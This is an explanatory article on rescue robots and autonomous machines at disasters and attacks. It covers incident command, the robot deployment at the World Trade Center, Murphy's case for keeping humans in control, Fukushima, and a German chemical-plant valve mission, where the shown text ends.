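# How autonomous machines should act after disasters and terror attacks

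## What does a disaster site need from a machine, and who is in charge there?

Rescue machines are robots, drones, boats and computer programs that help people respond to earthquakes, floods, building collapses and attacks. They look into places that rescuers cannot reach, map damage, carry supplies and help staff decide where to send teams. *Search and Rescue Robotics*, a handbook chapter by Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues on the field as it stood in 2006, traces the push to build them to the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, and the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City the same year. Their first recorded use was at the World Trade Center in September 2001. Some machines can now do part of this work without a driver, so someone has to decide where they should search, whom they should prioritize and whose orders they should follow.

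Most of the research concerns urban search and rescue, which means finding and freeing people trapped in damaged or collapsed buildings. According to Murphy and colleagues, about 80% of the survivors of urban disasters lie on top of the rubble or in plain view. The other 20% come from inside the rubble, though most of the victims are often there. The death rate peaks after 48 hours, and freeing one person usually takes four to ten hours. A machine is therefore most useful in the first two days and in voids, the spaces inside rubble where a person might survive.

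### One collapse, from the first hour to the last

Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey apartment building in Surfside, Florida, partly collapsed early on June 24, 2021. Downey's *Collapse of the Champlain Towers South Condominium* describes how the first crews used ladder trucks to rescue residents from the part still standing and removed people who were lightly trapped at the edge of the rubble. Their officers had no structural engineer to ask whether the rest of the building would hold. About 75 minutes after the first report, a firefighter radioed that a woman was still on a balcony and that the crew was about to do "a quick grab". The Miami Herald reported in *Surfside dispatch calls show fears a second tower collapse was coming soon* that the crew was told to clear out.

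Reconnaissance and search began during those rescues. The first officer to arrive had declared a mass-casualty incident, an event with more injured people than the responders present can treat at once. The declaration alerted the state. Technical rescue crews listed the hazards, divided the pile into search grids, shouted and listened for replies, sent dogs over the rubble and looked for voids. Structural engineers joined them before sunrise.

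The search then became slow, with more than 400 rescuers working the 1.4-acre site around the clock. Search specialists with dogs, cameras and listening gear checked an area, squads removed selected debris to open the next void, and the specialists checked again. A smouldering fire filled the pile with smoke and stopped work until crews dug the fire out. Lightning also stopped work. Meanwhile, an Israeli team interviewed the families of missing Jewish residents about furniture, jewellery and prosthetic implants. The team used belongings found in the debris to map where each person probably lay.

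At a collapse, doctors and paramedics try to reach people in the rubble and treat them during the hours it takes to free them. Murphy and colleagues call the lack of such care a major problem at Oklahoma City. Medics had little chance to provide it at Surfside, where 98 people died. Rescuers took four injured people from the top of the rubble in the first hours and nobody alive from the pile after that, according to the Miami Herald's *‘Bonded By Tragedy’ recounts 30 days in Surfside as families awaited answers*.

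On day 13 the team managing the incident changed the mission from rescue to recovery, which at a collapse mainly means retrieving the dead. Elapsed time was one consideration. Downey also lists the type of collapse, the presence of survivable voids, and outside factors such as fire and weather. A fire official whom Good Morning America quoted at the time explained the change by saying that pancaked floors leave the lowest chance of survival and that crews were finding human remains.

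The change from rescue to recovery matters to anyone programming a machine because it alters which risks are worth taking. During rescue, crews lift debris slowly and selectively, since a live person may be under it. In recovery, they can bring in cranes and demolition equipment and take the structure apart in layers. The decision to begin recovery assumes that the search has missed nobody, but the International Search and Rescue Advisory Group, a UN-backed network of rescue teams, notes in its operations manual that a "miracle" survivor may still turn up as crews dismantle the structure (INSARAG, 2020).

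Surfside was a single building. After an earthquake there may be thousands, and INSARAG divides the work into five levels:

1. A fast survey of the whole area. The surveyors must keep moving and must not stop to rescue anyone.
2. An assessment of one sector to pick out the sites where a live rescue looks possible.
3. A rapid search of those sites, usually a few hours at each.
4. A full search that enters most or all of the survivable voids.
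5. Total coverage, usually to recover the dead.

Although it sounds callous, a team at the first level does not stop when it hears a survivor, because stopping would leave the rest of the city unsurveyed. At the second level, the manual lets a team that finds someone alive stay or carry on, depending on the situation and its briefing. A drone on a survey flight will face the same choice.

### Zones, and why commanders ration entry

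Responders divide a dangerous site into rings. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the area with actual or possible contamination the hot zone. People enter and leave the hot zone through the warm zone around it, where they also decontaminate. The cold zone is clean ground for planning and staging. The scheme comes from chemical spills, but collapse sites work in a similar way, with falling concrete as the hazard.

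At Surfside, once crews had gotten survivors out of the part of the building still standing, commanders barred entry to it and banned surface work within 40 feet of it. Engineers monitored it day and night with survey instruments that detect very small movements. When a rescuer heard sounds like a column shifting, everyone left the pile, and the engineers widened the ban to 100 feet, which put more of the rubble out of reach. Commanders lifted the restriction only after a contractor demolished the remaining structure on July 4.

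Even where entry was allowed, a squad worked on the pile for only 30 to 45 minutes in the Florida heat, then left to decontaminate and rest while another took over. Supervisors must also keep count of everyone inside and get them out if the alarm sounds. If a machine can do a squad's looking, the squad saves some of its limited working time. The machine still has to go through the same decontamination line on the way out, which is one reason Murphy and colleagues want rescue robots to be waterproof.

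### Who gives the orders

American responders use the incident command system, which is part of a national framework first published by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 2004. According to FEMA's *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*, the framework grew out of a Californian firefighting scheme of the 1970s. One person, the incident commander, is in overall charge of the response at the site. Section chiefs for operations, planning, logistics and finance report to the commander, and a safety officer watches for hazards. The operations section is divided into divisions, which each cover an area, and groups, which each cover a function such as search. International teams similarly divide the area into lettered sectors, with numbered worksites inside them.

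Each responder reports to only one supervisor. A firefighter assigned to an incident, for example, stops taking assignments from their usual boss at the station. FEMA's *Lesson 3*, a training text on the framework, explains that this rule prevents the confusion caused by conflicting instructions. Its guideline is about five subordinates per supervisor.

Work assignments, requests for resources and progress reports must follow the chain of command, but other information about the incident can pass directly to whoever needs it. A robot fits quite well into the category of "single resource", which FEMA's *Lesson 2 Overview* defines as a person, a crew, or a piece of equipment together with the people who run it, under an identified supervisor. The robot and its crew would take tasks from one supervisor, and its pictures could go to anyone on the site who needs them.

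Some incidents have no single commander. When several agencies share authority, they can form a unified command, whose members agree on one set of objectives and issue them jointly. Surfside's unified command included the county fire service, police, the medical examiner, and town, county, state and federal bodies. Individual responders still had one supervisor each. Authority also shifted during the incident. According to Downey, the police took over from the fire service when rescue turned to recovery. The Hill's *Surfside condo recovery mission ends 29 days after collapse* reports a press release in which the county announced the handover of the search itself only on day 29. A machine on that site for the month would have come under a different agency partway through, though the accounts differ on when.

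Outside teams should come only when the authorities ask for them. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, fire crews poured into Florida, and the state could not house, feed or coordinate them. At Surfside the state called in its remaining search teams in phases, and they took 12 to 15 hours on average from activation to starting work, according to EMS1's *The Surfside condo collapse*, also by Downey. That is a large part of 48 hours, so the article's advice is to call teams early and turn them back if necessary. The rule on requests is applied more loosely in practice. Downey could not establish who had requested the Israeli team, and thought its help was a tremendous benefit.

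The same principle applies between countries as a matter of sovereignty. INSARAG's *Foz do Iguaçu Declaration 2026* (2026) reaffirms that the affected state is responsible for initiating and coordinating foreign help on its territory. It also encourages the use of artificial intelligence "where appropriate", without specifying where that is.

### What an attack adds

After a bombing, the rubble is evidence as well as a place where people may be alive. Investigators want it left alone and rescuers need to move it, so the command system lets a commander add a function for intelligence and investigations. Police then have authority alongside the fire service from the start. An attacker may also still be at large, or may have left a second device to target the rescuers.

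The response to the bombing of Manchester Arena in England, which killed 22 people on May 22, 2017, shows how badly coordination between emergency services can fail. After receiving reports of gunshot injuries, the police duty officer declared Operation Plato, the national plan for responding to a roaming armed terrorist. National guidance then kept firefighters away from the area, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Manchester Arena inquiry examines emergency response to suicide bombing* (2021). The public inquiry later found that the officer had neither told the other services about the declaration nor kept it under review. It also found that the police had failed to consider dividing the scene into zones, according to Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*. Zones would have let commanders close some parts of the site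 and open others. The fire service arrived too late to give the help it could have given. In Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*, its chief called the service's response that night "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective".

Poor communication between the services was first on the inquiry's list of failures. Perhaps a robot should have gone in where firefighters could not, but its camera feed would not have fixed that problem if it reached only one of the three services.

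After a chemical, biological or radiological attack, the hot zone can stretch for kilometres, and commanders may bar doctors from it. Rescuers in protective suits may be unable to carry out all the victims, so Murphy and colleagues see a use for robots that transport casualties and link them to a doctor outside. There may also be no single site to command. FEMA's *NIMS Basic* (2006) warns that dispersed or slowly unfolding events strain the usual command structure, and provides for an area command above the local commands.

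### The machines and their jobs

| Machine | Job | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small tracked robots | Enter voids too tight or dangerous for people and dogs, with a camera and two-way sound | Debris can jam or strip the tracks |
| Large ground robots | Move heavy rubble, enter gas-filled spaces | Need a trailer and a cleared path |
| Legged robots | Cross steps and broken ground | Complex machinery in a harsh setting |
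| Drones | Survey wide areas, inspect upper floors, map toxic plumes | Too little room to fly inside rubble |
| Boats and underwater vehicles | Inspect bridges and sea walls, look for bodies | Currents and debris, especially under water |
| Software | Read aerial images for damage, advise staff on where to send teams or whom to treat first | Works only from the data that people and sensors supply |

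A robot's size determines how soon it can start work. One that fits in a backpack can go in with the first crews, over debris and up ladders, while anything larger has to wait for a path. The type of disaster matters as much as the robot's size. An earthquake or hurricane damages thousands of mostly small buildings over a wide area, so aerial views are the most useful, and a ground robot that needs someone to break down each door is less useful than a dog. Small ground robots are most useful after a bombing or a single building collapse, where victims are buried in one deep pile. Drones can still help at such sites. *Champlain Towers South Collapse* (Werner, 2022), which drew on interviews with responders, found that drones had been crucial at Surfside.

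### How much the machine decides

In teleoperation, a person drives the machine from a distance and decides every movement. Every robot that Murphy and colleagues could count at a disaster by 2006 worked this way. Under supervised autonomy, the machine carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can take over, as when a drone flies a preset route while its pilot monitors it. Under full autonomy, the machine chooses and carries out its actions with no person involved during the task. An example would be a robot that crawled under the rubble beyond radio range, picked its own path and came back with a map.

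Rescuers do not always want more autonomy. Drones that could fly preset routes by themselves were available after the 2005 hurricanes in the United States, but responders preferred to steer them. *The future of rescue robotics* (Nosengo, 2019) reports on a research review that included interviews with seven rescue experts from five countries. The experts saw robots as tools to support their work and wanted a human in the loop because priorities at a site can change quickly. Seven people is a small sample, and their doubts were partly about reliability, which engineers can improve.

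Whoever or whatever does the looking, it can err in two directions. A false alarm is a report of a casualty or injury that is not there. A miss is a casualty or injury that is there and that nobody reports. Both kinds of error also occur in triage, the sorting of injured people by who should get treatment or evacuation first. (INSARAG's "worksite triage" sorts buildings, a different task.)

Rescue teams already handle false alarms and misses differently. When a team finds signs of a survivor, it calls a second team to verify them before anyone starts to dig. Misses are harder to guard against, and INSARAG openly accepts some of them. Its rapid search may not find deeply buried people, but it allows teams to reach every site on the list. People make both errors too. After a mudslide at La Conchita, California, in 2005, searchers spent several days looking for six missing people who were out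 of the state on holiday.

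## What did robots do at the World Trade Center in 2001, and what did they teach?

The Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), a new non-profit group led by the retired army officer John Blitch, brought the robots to the World Trade Center. Blitch had helped in the rescue work after the Oklahoma City bombing and then studied rescue robots for a master's degree. Until a few months before September 2001, he had run a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that developed robots small enough for one or two people to carry on their backs. Four teams took part: the manufacturers Foster-Miller and iRobot, a US Navy group from San Diego, and researchers from the University of South Florida led by Robin Murphy.

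Murphy's team joined the search and kept the archive. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) gives figures for September 11 to 21, when there was still a chance of finding survivors. Many of the figures come from a student's thesis that analysed the tapes from the robots' cameras. The record is incomplete because someone taped over two runs from September 12. The police also did not allow filming of the surroundings, which is why few pictures show where the robots went in.

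Murphy was also judging a project of her own, so it helps to have a second account. Platt, in *The Use of Robots as a Search Tool*, described the deployment for a firefighters' magazine. David Platt was an army sergeant whose team arrived on September 23, and Murphy says the article misdescribes what happened before then. I've therefore gone

 with Murphy where the two disagree about that period.

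### Who the robot crews worked for

The crews had expected to work under Raymond Downey, head of special operations at the New York fire department, according to SpaceNews' *Robot “babies” go where rescue workers and dogs cannot*. Downey died when the towers collapsed. (The Surfside accounts are by a different Downey.)

According to Platt, the early crews did not know who was in charge or whom to report to. Official channels gave them credentials but no assignments. They had better luck approaching battalion chiefs on the pile or joining a federal search team for its shift. Murphy describes a more orderly process, but the two accounts are compatible. Until the morning of September 13, a crew would talk to a sector chief or another authority on the rubble, who sent it to a void. After that, the site had formal access control, and CRASAR mostly lent robots and operators to the search task forces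 working under FEMA, usually Indiana's.

The task forces decided which robot and which operator to take, since they were responsible for the safety of CRASAR's civilians. They preferred robots that were easy to drive and operators with rescue experience, who needed less supervision. Operators without field experience stayed off the pile. CRASAR also gave task force members quick lessons so that they could drive the robot themselves in especially dangerous voids. It took about two days to reach this arrangement, which is close to the American command rules' requirement that a robot and its crew take tasks from one supervisor.

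### Why only the smallest robots went in

About 12 robots reached New York, according to *CRASAR's search and rescue robots assist rescue workers* (2002), but only three models went onto the rubble pile during the rescue phase. Inuktun made two of them, the micro-Tracs and the micro-VGTV, to inspect pipes and air ducts. Each was a tracked vehicle the size of a shoebox that weighed 4.5 kg and had a colour camera, two-way sound and a top speed of under 8 cm a second. A cable, or tether, carried its power and signals. The micro-VGTV could change shape, for example to raise its front over an obstacle. The third model was Foster-Miller's Solem, a 15 kg bomb-disposal robot with a radio link, a black-and-white camera and a top speed of half a metre a second.

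Transport ruled out some of the larger machines. The federal teams were housed at a convention centre four miles away and travelled to the site by commercial bus, so any robot that did not fit in the luggage bay or on a seat stayed behind. Size also mattered at the site, where most of the voids were less than a metre wide. Murphy's group had worked on a larger "mother" robot to carry small ones to the search area, but SpaceNews reports that the severity of the damage prevented its use.

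The Packbot, made by iRobot, was small enough for the bus and would have moved better than the others in larger voids. The FEMA teams turned it down because it was obviously an early prototype. It still went into damaged buildings nearby unofficially, as did a Navy robot. Closed doors got in the way there, even though the buildings were largely intact and looked easier to move through. Water from the sprinklers had also turned the dust on the stairs to mud, so the Packbot could not climb all the way up. Platt concedes that human teams were better and faster at searching whole floors.

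### Four searches in eleven days

The Twin Towers had steel frames, with concrete only in the floors, and they came down almost vertically. Few voids remained above street level, so the best hope of finding survivors was in the basements. Crews wanted to clear the rubble above as fast as possible but could not see inside it to plan where to dig. The robots therefore looked both for people and for a way down to the basements.

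Other search tools did badly. Fire interfered with the scent that dogs follow, and rain later washed it away. A camera on a pole could see only about 2 metres into a void, while the robots routinely went in 5 to 20 metres. Many of the pole cameras also melted in the first hours.

CRASAR's crews went out eight times between September 11 and 21, and on four of those shifts a robot entered the rubble:

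| Date | Place | Voids searched | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Cedar Street | 2 | micro-Tracs |
| September 12–13 | Tower 1 | 4 | micro-Tracs |
| September 16–17 | Building 4 | 1 | Solem |
| September 18–19 | Tower 2 | 1 | micro-Tracs, micro-VGTV |

The average robot visit to a void lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds, and the longest lasted 24 minutes 40 seconds. At that average, one visit to each of the eight voids would take about 54 minutes in total.

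In the 12-hour shift that began at 7 p.m. on September 18, which Murphy presents as representative, the robots searched for 13 minutes. A Virginia task force asked for robots to look into a hollow steel beam in the rubble of Tower 2. The micro-Tracs searched for about six and a half minutes before it broke down. The micro-VGTV then searched the same void for about as long and also broke down. Two people fetched a spare robot from the convention centre, and the crew used its parts to repair both. The group then moved to a new position and waited.

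The robots were used so little mainly because there was little to search. Even rescue teams often spent 12 hours without getting onto the pile because it was too dangerous. Murphy still thinks the task forces underused the robots. None of them knew about the technology, and many pictured the much larger machines that bomb squads use. Platt recalls searchers who stopped at a wall of rubble where the robot crews could see pipes and air-conditioning ducts to drive robots into.

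The robots found no survivors, but they did find human remains. A map in Murphy's article marks about five sets, while EHS Today's *What Roboticists Learned From 9/11 Search and Rescue Efforts* (2002), a report on a talk by Murphy, puts the number at about 10. The higher figure may include remains found during the recovery phase or in later viewings of the tapes. Rescue workers judge this kind of search by the number of survivors, so neither figure matters much to them.

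Murphy calls the deployment a success, mainly because the rescue community accepted the robots. But no FEMA team owned a rescue robot in 2004. A decade later, according to CRASAR's anniversary post *9/11*, responders had borrowed the robots in 35 of the 36 disasters with reported robot use. They were evidently willing to use a robot that someone else brought, which is a weaker kind of acceptance than buying one and training with it.

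The robots got more work after the rescue phase ended. From September 24 to October 2 they mostly inspected structures, especially the retaining wall around the site, and carried gas detectors into spaces that people were about to enter. Crews lowered some of them 60 or 70 feet on their cables. The searches were longer, and the crews could plan them in advance. Three agencies gave out assignments at once, and Platt's team had to rank the requests before sending out its few machines.

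### What went wrong

The only robot lost during the rescue phase was the Solem, on the night of September 16–17. A crane had opened a network of three tunnels at Building 4, and the searchers had 20 minutes before the cranes started again. A person could have crawled in, but getting a permit for a safe entry would have taken longer than that. The task force chose the Solem because it was the fastest robot available. Its radio link cut in and out for 1 minute 40 seconds in all, and failed completely seven minutes into the run, when the robot was on its way back and 30 to 40 feet from the entrance. The safety rope broke when the operators pulled on it.

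Platt adds that the robot had caught on steel reinforcing bars, that a nearby fire kept people from going in after it, and that the robot fell to a lower level. Murphy said in a talk covered by EHS Today that the antennas had shorted across some of the bars. A stronger rope might have saved the robot, and crews switched to steel cable in the recovery phase. Foster-Miller built a replacement that could run on a tether. Murphy also argued that robots need enough intelligence to recognise such trouble and free themselves, an early argument for some autonomy after lost contact.

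The tethers on the other robots avoided the radio problem, but they tangled. One robot drove from street level down into a boiler room, and on the way back its cable caught in steel bars. It had found a promising void, so rescuers shored up the opening and went in, picking up the robot on their way. On the tapes, someone other than the driver had to intervene with the cable more than twice a minute. On average, handlers had to pull on it 7.75 times per run to keep it from snagging, and used it another 9.25 times to help the robot over an obstacle or deeper into the pile.

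Heat and debris stopped several machines. One Inuktun lost a track inside a hot void, probably because the rubber had softened and expanded, and its search stopped until a new track arrived. Platt found that melted tracks were fairly common. A quarter-inch piece of metal jammed in the eighth-inch gap between the track and body of a micro-Tracs. The last working Inuktun was on fire when the crew pulled it out, because water from the fire hoses had reached its exposed wiring.

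CRASAR also had thermal cameras, which fire crews like because they show a warm body even under grey dust. But the inside of the pile was so hot that it would have hidden a body's heat. Platt says instead that the cameras could not survive the heat. Either way, the searchers had to rely on ordinary video.

That video was poor. Loose paper filled most of the voids, and the robots often sank into it. Something blocked the camera for 18% of each run on average, which is more than a minute of a typical visit. For another 8.9% of the time, a robot was stuck on top of debris or in the wrong shape for the terrain. Experienced operators spent about 10% of their Inuktun runs adjusting the headlights, even though they knew the camera's automatic brightness correction cancelled out the change. They told the researchers they were trying anything to get a better view.

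The people watching the video made the most serious error. The camera recorded three sets of remains in the beam at Tower 2, but numerous task force members viewed the tape repeatedly at the site and identified only one. They were trained, but physically and mentally exhausted. Firefighters in Florida noticed the other two sets when they reviewed the recording later. Nobody can say how many other remains the viewers missed, because no independent record exists of what lay in the voids.

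CRASAR's *Anniversary of 9/11 and human-robot interaction* (2012) concludes that the robots were physically good enough and that the interaction between people and robots needed the most improvement. This seems to overrate the hardware, since Murphy was still stressing the need for mechanically better machines in 2004, and both robots broke down on the representative shift. However, a sturdier track would not have helped anyone see the other two sets of remains.

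### Used like a search dog

Casper and Murphy (2003), in *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response*, treated the deployment as the first chance to study how people and robots work together in a real rescue. They made 17 findings on how conditions at the site affected that work, covering the skills that people and robots showed and lacked, the details of the search task, the social side of the work, and what information people passed on and when. From these they drew 11 recommendations, including research on how to organise the group and on users' confidence in the machine; interfaces that help the operator perceive the scene; and formal models of the robot's state, the state of the world and what the searchers have already observed.

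Murphy expected rescuers to use robots much as they use search dogs. Searchers pick out a void, the handler carries the robot there and puts it in, everyone looks at what it sends back, and they move to the next void. This suits small robots in voids too narrow for a person or too deep for a camera on a pole, and in larger spaces that people may not enter until someone has declared them safe, which can take up to eight hours.

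A robot used this way has to be ready at once. On several occasions, rescuers walked away rather than wait for a robot to start up. The crews learned to keep the robots switched on at the edge of the pile, which cut the time between a request to look inside a void and the first picture to under two minutes. Platt had the same experience in the later weeks, when the operation moved on without any equipment that wasn't ready the moment someone needed it.

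Murphy also wanted every robot to carry a colour camera, since a patch of colour in grey dust may be a person who is bleeding or has shaken some dust off. Two-way sound would let rescuers talk to a survivor. The control unit should record video, so that commanders and the crew who will dig can see what the searchers saw. Robots should be able to run upside down, because a narrow void may leave no room to turn back over. Every robot should have at least a safety rope, although Murphy had predicted in the 2002 talk that tethers would largely disappear.

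### Are two operators nine times better than one?

At the World Trade Center, a robot needed two people, one to drive and one to handle the cable. Murphy's group came to think that the second person mattered even more for helping the driver look. CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016) recalls that Casper had documented before the attack that a lone operator could drive a robot through rubble but might go straight past a victim in front of it. The post compares this with looking for an unfamiliar address in traffic, where it helps to have a passenger looking too.

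*Up from the Rubble*, which draws on CRASAR's data from three disasters and nine realistic field exercises, reports that two operators working together were nine times more likely to find a victim. Most robotics research at the time assumed one operator per robot or tried to have one person run several. The paper also concludes that the main bottleneck for robot autonomy is understanding the scene, and that navigation is a smaller problem.

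CRASAR's 2016 post credits the nine-fold result to Jennifer Burke's doctoral thesis, *RSVP* (2006), but the experiment in the thesis tested something else. Burke studied 50 members of rescue task forces during training exercises in California and New Jersey. They worked in 25 pairs, using a robot to search a confined rubble pile for mannequins. Burke varied whether the partners shared the robot's view and whether they were in the same place, and measured performance by the number of mannequins found.

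Everyone in this study worked in a pair, so it cannot show how much better a pair does than one person. It gives some support to sharing a view, since teams' use of it predicted how many mannequins they found. However, that result was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and differences between the two sites complicated it. Whether partners were together or apart made no significant difference to the number found.

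A second viewer probably helps a lot, judging by what happened with the tape from Tower 2, but the factor of nine is too precise for the evidence, and I would not plan staffing around it. Platt found that one-person crews fitted in well because they could move fast, and that the largest useful crew was two. But he also describes more than a dozen inspectors, health officials and firefighters watching one robot's video and directing it, so a small crew can carry the robot while many people watch the screen.

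### Why Murphy advised against full autonomy

*Trial by Fire* calls autonomous control "unrealistic at this time and undesirable for the near term". It was unrealistic for engineering reasons. A robot in rubble sees from a few inches above the ground through a narrow field of view. Obstacles are so dense that it often cannot go around them, hazards lie above it as well as below, and it will probably have to descend vertically at some point. The laser rangefinders that robots used to map their surroundings were too big for an Inuktun to carry, and they scanned in a single plane, which is of doubtful use in a space that is tight in every direction. The terrain quickly made distance readings based on wheel or track turns worthless, and satellite positioning would not have worked inside the pile.

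Murphy expected navigation to be automated sooner than victim detection. If trained people could not recognise remains on the screen, software of that period had little chance of detecting them reliably without raising too many false alarms. She saw more promise in programs that enhance the image or mark regions for a person to check.

The second half of the judgement is that rescuers did not trust full autonomy and would not use robots they did not accept. Murphy also rejected a popular idea of the time, in which hundreds of insect-sized robots search the rubble by themselves and report to a single operator. She thought it was physically impractical and did not fit how rescue organisations work.

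The World Trade Center deployment showed how hard it is to drive robots through rubble and interpret the pictures, but not whether a machine with some autonomy would have done better. Neither the Inuktuns nor the Solem had an interface through which a computer could control them. Some useful software did exist. The Packbot's predecessor could detect that it had flipped over and right itself, and other programs could flag skin colour, heat, motion and changes in colour. Researchers had demonstrated those programs at a fire academy a year earlier, but could not readily transfer them to the Packbot.

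The engineering objections were likely to weaken as sensors shrank and software improved. Murphy expected better robot platforms and sensors to give a more complete picture of the scene within five to eight years. Her later argument for keeping a person at the controls depends less on technology. According to CRASAR's 2016 post, researchers before the attack had thought they would give a robot a task and it would go off, do it and come back. But responders wanted a live view so they could change the plan when they saw something unexpected. The post says they prefer teleoperation for almost every task, even with drones and boats. In an interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025), Murphy again said that her group had first assumed all its robots would be autonomous, and had learned that people and robots must cooperate.

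This is a good argument while the link holds, but it is much weaker once the robot loses contact, as the Solem did, because there is no longer a live view to protect.

### What was peculiar to this collapse

The rubble at the World Trade Center differed from that of most commercial buildings, which have reinforced concrete frames. Many of the voids were the insides of hollow steel beams, 30 by 60 cm across and over 10 metres long. Fire and the force of the collapse had destroyed the furniture, carpets and curtains that usually catch on a robot, and there were no big lumps of concrete to climb. Murphy judged these voids easier for a robot than an ordinary rubble pile, but the heat and the paper added difficulty. A plan based only on this site would therefore underrate some obstacles and overrate others.

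The robots also played an unusual role in the search. At a more typical collapse, dogs or listening devices would first find an area with signs of life, a camera on a pole would check the nearer voids, and robots would search the deeper ones. In New York the dogs and pole cameras were of little use, and a large part of the robots' job was to find routes to the basement. The robots also reached no survivors, so we can learn very little from the deployment about how a robot should behave once it reaches a living person.

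Decontamination may also have been unusual at the World Trade Center. Murphy reports no major difficulty with it, because the fires had burned the remains so severely that there was no blood to wash off. Platt, writing mainly about the later weeks, says that crews had to decontaminate and rinse everything that left the site, and ranks waterproofing among the most important features. Both accounts support making robots waterproof, since Murphy expected other disasters to be messier.

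The lessons about size, cables and short runs have held up better elsewhere. CRASAR took part in three more exercises with realistically damaged buildings, and Murphy concluded that a robot would normally need 30 minutes or less to search for victims. CRASAR later posted a list of cases that favoured small tethered robots, which included building collapses in Germany and the United States, two Italian earthquakes and several mine disasters. The lesson that tired people miss things on a screen probably applies elsewhere too, since it has no obvious connection to steel.

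### What the robot contests had got wrong

A few weeks before the attack, robots had competed in a mock urban search and rescue event. Several of the people who went to New York had helped to run it, including Blitch, who served on the rules committee and as a judge. In *AAAI/RoboCup-2001 Urban Search and Rescue Events*, Murphy, Blitch and Casper (2002) compared the contest with their experience at the World Trade Center. They thought most of the basic rules were realistic because they reflected how rescuers would deploy a robot. They wrote that the test course and the competitors' hardware or software approaches "missed the mark".

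The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had designed the course. *Robots Run Obstacle Course* describes a version at a conference in Austin, Texas, with three rooms from a collapsed building, each more damaged than the last, and heating pads in place of victims. Murphy found the voids at the World Trade Center far more demanding than this course, although she considered them easier than ordinary rubble. A robot trained to look for warm spots would also have failed there because the whole pile was hot.

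Many of the techniques researchers had developed needed sensors too large for a robot that fits in a backpack, let alone one the size of a shoebox. Uncrewed Systems Technology reports that more than two decades later, Murphy still warns academics against building a plywood copy of the last disaster. She prefers to measure features common to the places where rescue robots work.

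## What have rescue machines done since 2001, and how much did they do by themselves?

Since 2001, responders have used robots mostly to inspect, measure and map places that were too dangerous for people, usually with a person driving them. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) reports 35 documented deployments of disaster robots worldwide. The Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR) took part in 15 of them and formally analysed nine others, so much of the evidence comes from one group. According to the paper, the "rescue" part of the response has particular room for improvement.

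In the narrow sense used here, search means finding a living person, and rescue means reaching them and getting them out. A robot that inspects a building or maps damage does neither, although a commander may use its pictures to decide where to send a team. Responders at Surfside thought drones had been crucial, but nobody came out of the rubble alive after the first hours. The drones may well have made the work faster or safer, but we can't tell that from the number of survivors.

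People with hand-powered tools still do most of the rescuing because the work takes complex planning and cooperation, according to *HRI Challenges Influencing Low Usage of Robotic Systems in Disaster Response* (2024). Rubble can also block machines. When a building collapsed in Cologne, Germany, in 2009, the debris kept ground robots from advancing, according to *Deployment of Aerial Robots after a major fire of an industrial hall* (2021).

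### Fukushima: a month of waiting, then a few readings

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Hydrogen explosions then seriously damaged three of the reactor buildings (Yoshida, Kawatsuma and colleagues, *Emergency response to the nuclear accident*, 2012). The plant's owner, TEPCO, needed to know the conditions inside before it could send people in.

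iRobot supplied two Packbots, the model that FEMA's teams had turned down in New York. By 2011 the US military had used versions of it for years, and NASA JPL's *NASA Technology Looks Inside Japan's Nuclear Reactor* notes that the robots carried several cameras and sensors for hazardous materials. They still sat in Japan for about a month. Scientific American's *Robot measures radiation at Fukishima Daiichi site, verdict unclear* blames the radiation and heat, which threatened to stop them working. In April, TEPCO took the chance and sent a remote-controlled Packbot into two reactor buildings on a Sunday and a third the next day. Its job was to measure radiation, oxygen and temperature.

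TEPCO's staff had to learn to drive the robots during the emergency. The employee who took the Packbots to the plant told eNewsPF that they were "the first robot I encountered in my entire life". iRobot's engineers made a step-by-step video guide for the operators.

*Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* (Kawatsuma, Fukushima and Okada, 2012) reports that unmanned construction machines and robots from the United States and Sweden scouted and cleared rubble outdoors, while two Japanese robots, Quince and JAEA-3, scouted inside the buildings. Quince arrived about three months after the accident and surveyed one building up to the fifth floor. More than 20 robots worked in the emergency phase, and two did not come back. Cables limited how far some robots could go, much as they had in New York.

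Japan had to borrow robots for Fukushima in 2011, although it had started developing its own for nuclear disasters after a fatal accident in 1999. A Japanese robotics manager told the Los Angeles Times that the authorities had then decided there would be no accident and scrapped the effort (*Japan looks abroad for high-tech help at Fukushima plant*, 2011). Kawatsuma and colleagues write that the robots developed after 1999 could not work when the 2011 accident happened. They stress that a country needs an emergency response scheme before a disaster. Without one, its robots will probably lack maintained parts and trained drivers when they are needed.

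Later inspections of the damaged reactors went worse. CIO's *robotics industry learns from successes failures fukushima* describes a robot called Scorpion that got stuck on its way to measure temperature and radiation, so the crew cut its cable and abandoned it. Another robot got stuck in a grating, and radiation disabled a third. In response to the grating incident, TEPCO planned to equip future robots with lasers to check for obstacles and openings as they moved.

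### The valve that a robot opened

The clearest recent case of a robot changing the course of an emergency was at a German chemical plant. In *Lessons from the Field*, Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) describe the mission they carried out with local fire and emergency services and the German Rescue Robotics Center, which plans and advises on such deployments.

The plant had a fire in November 2024. Two weeks later, staff discovered a highly explosive gas in a damaged reactor, and the responders kept everyone about 200 metres away. The responders wanted to pump in a gas that would make the contents harmless. To do that, someone had to turn a valve next to the reactor by at least 45 degrees, and turning it might have set off an explosion.

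The team chose a commercial tracked robot, the Telemax Hybrid, because it was precise enough for the job and small enough for people to carry up the narrow stairwell. Robots from other emergency units were too big and heavy. In a rehearsal on a similar valve in another building, the robot could reach the lever but risked tipping over. The plant's locksmith shop therefore built an extension for the arm, with a loop of metal rope at the end. Unlike a rigid gripper, the loop could pull the lever even if the driver's aim was slightly off. The team fixed the extension firmly to the gripper because dropping it might have caused the explosion they were trying to prevent.

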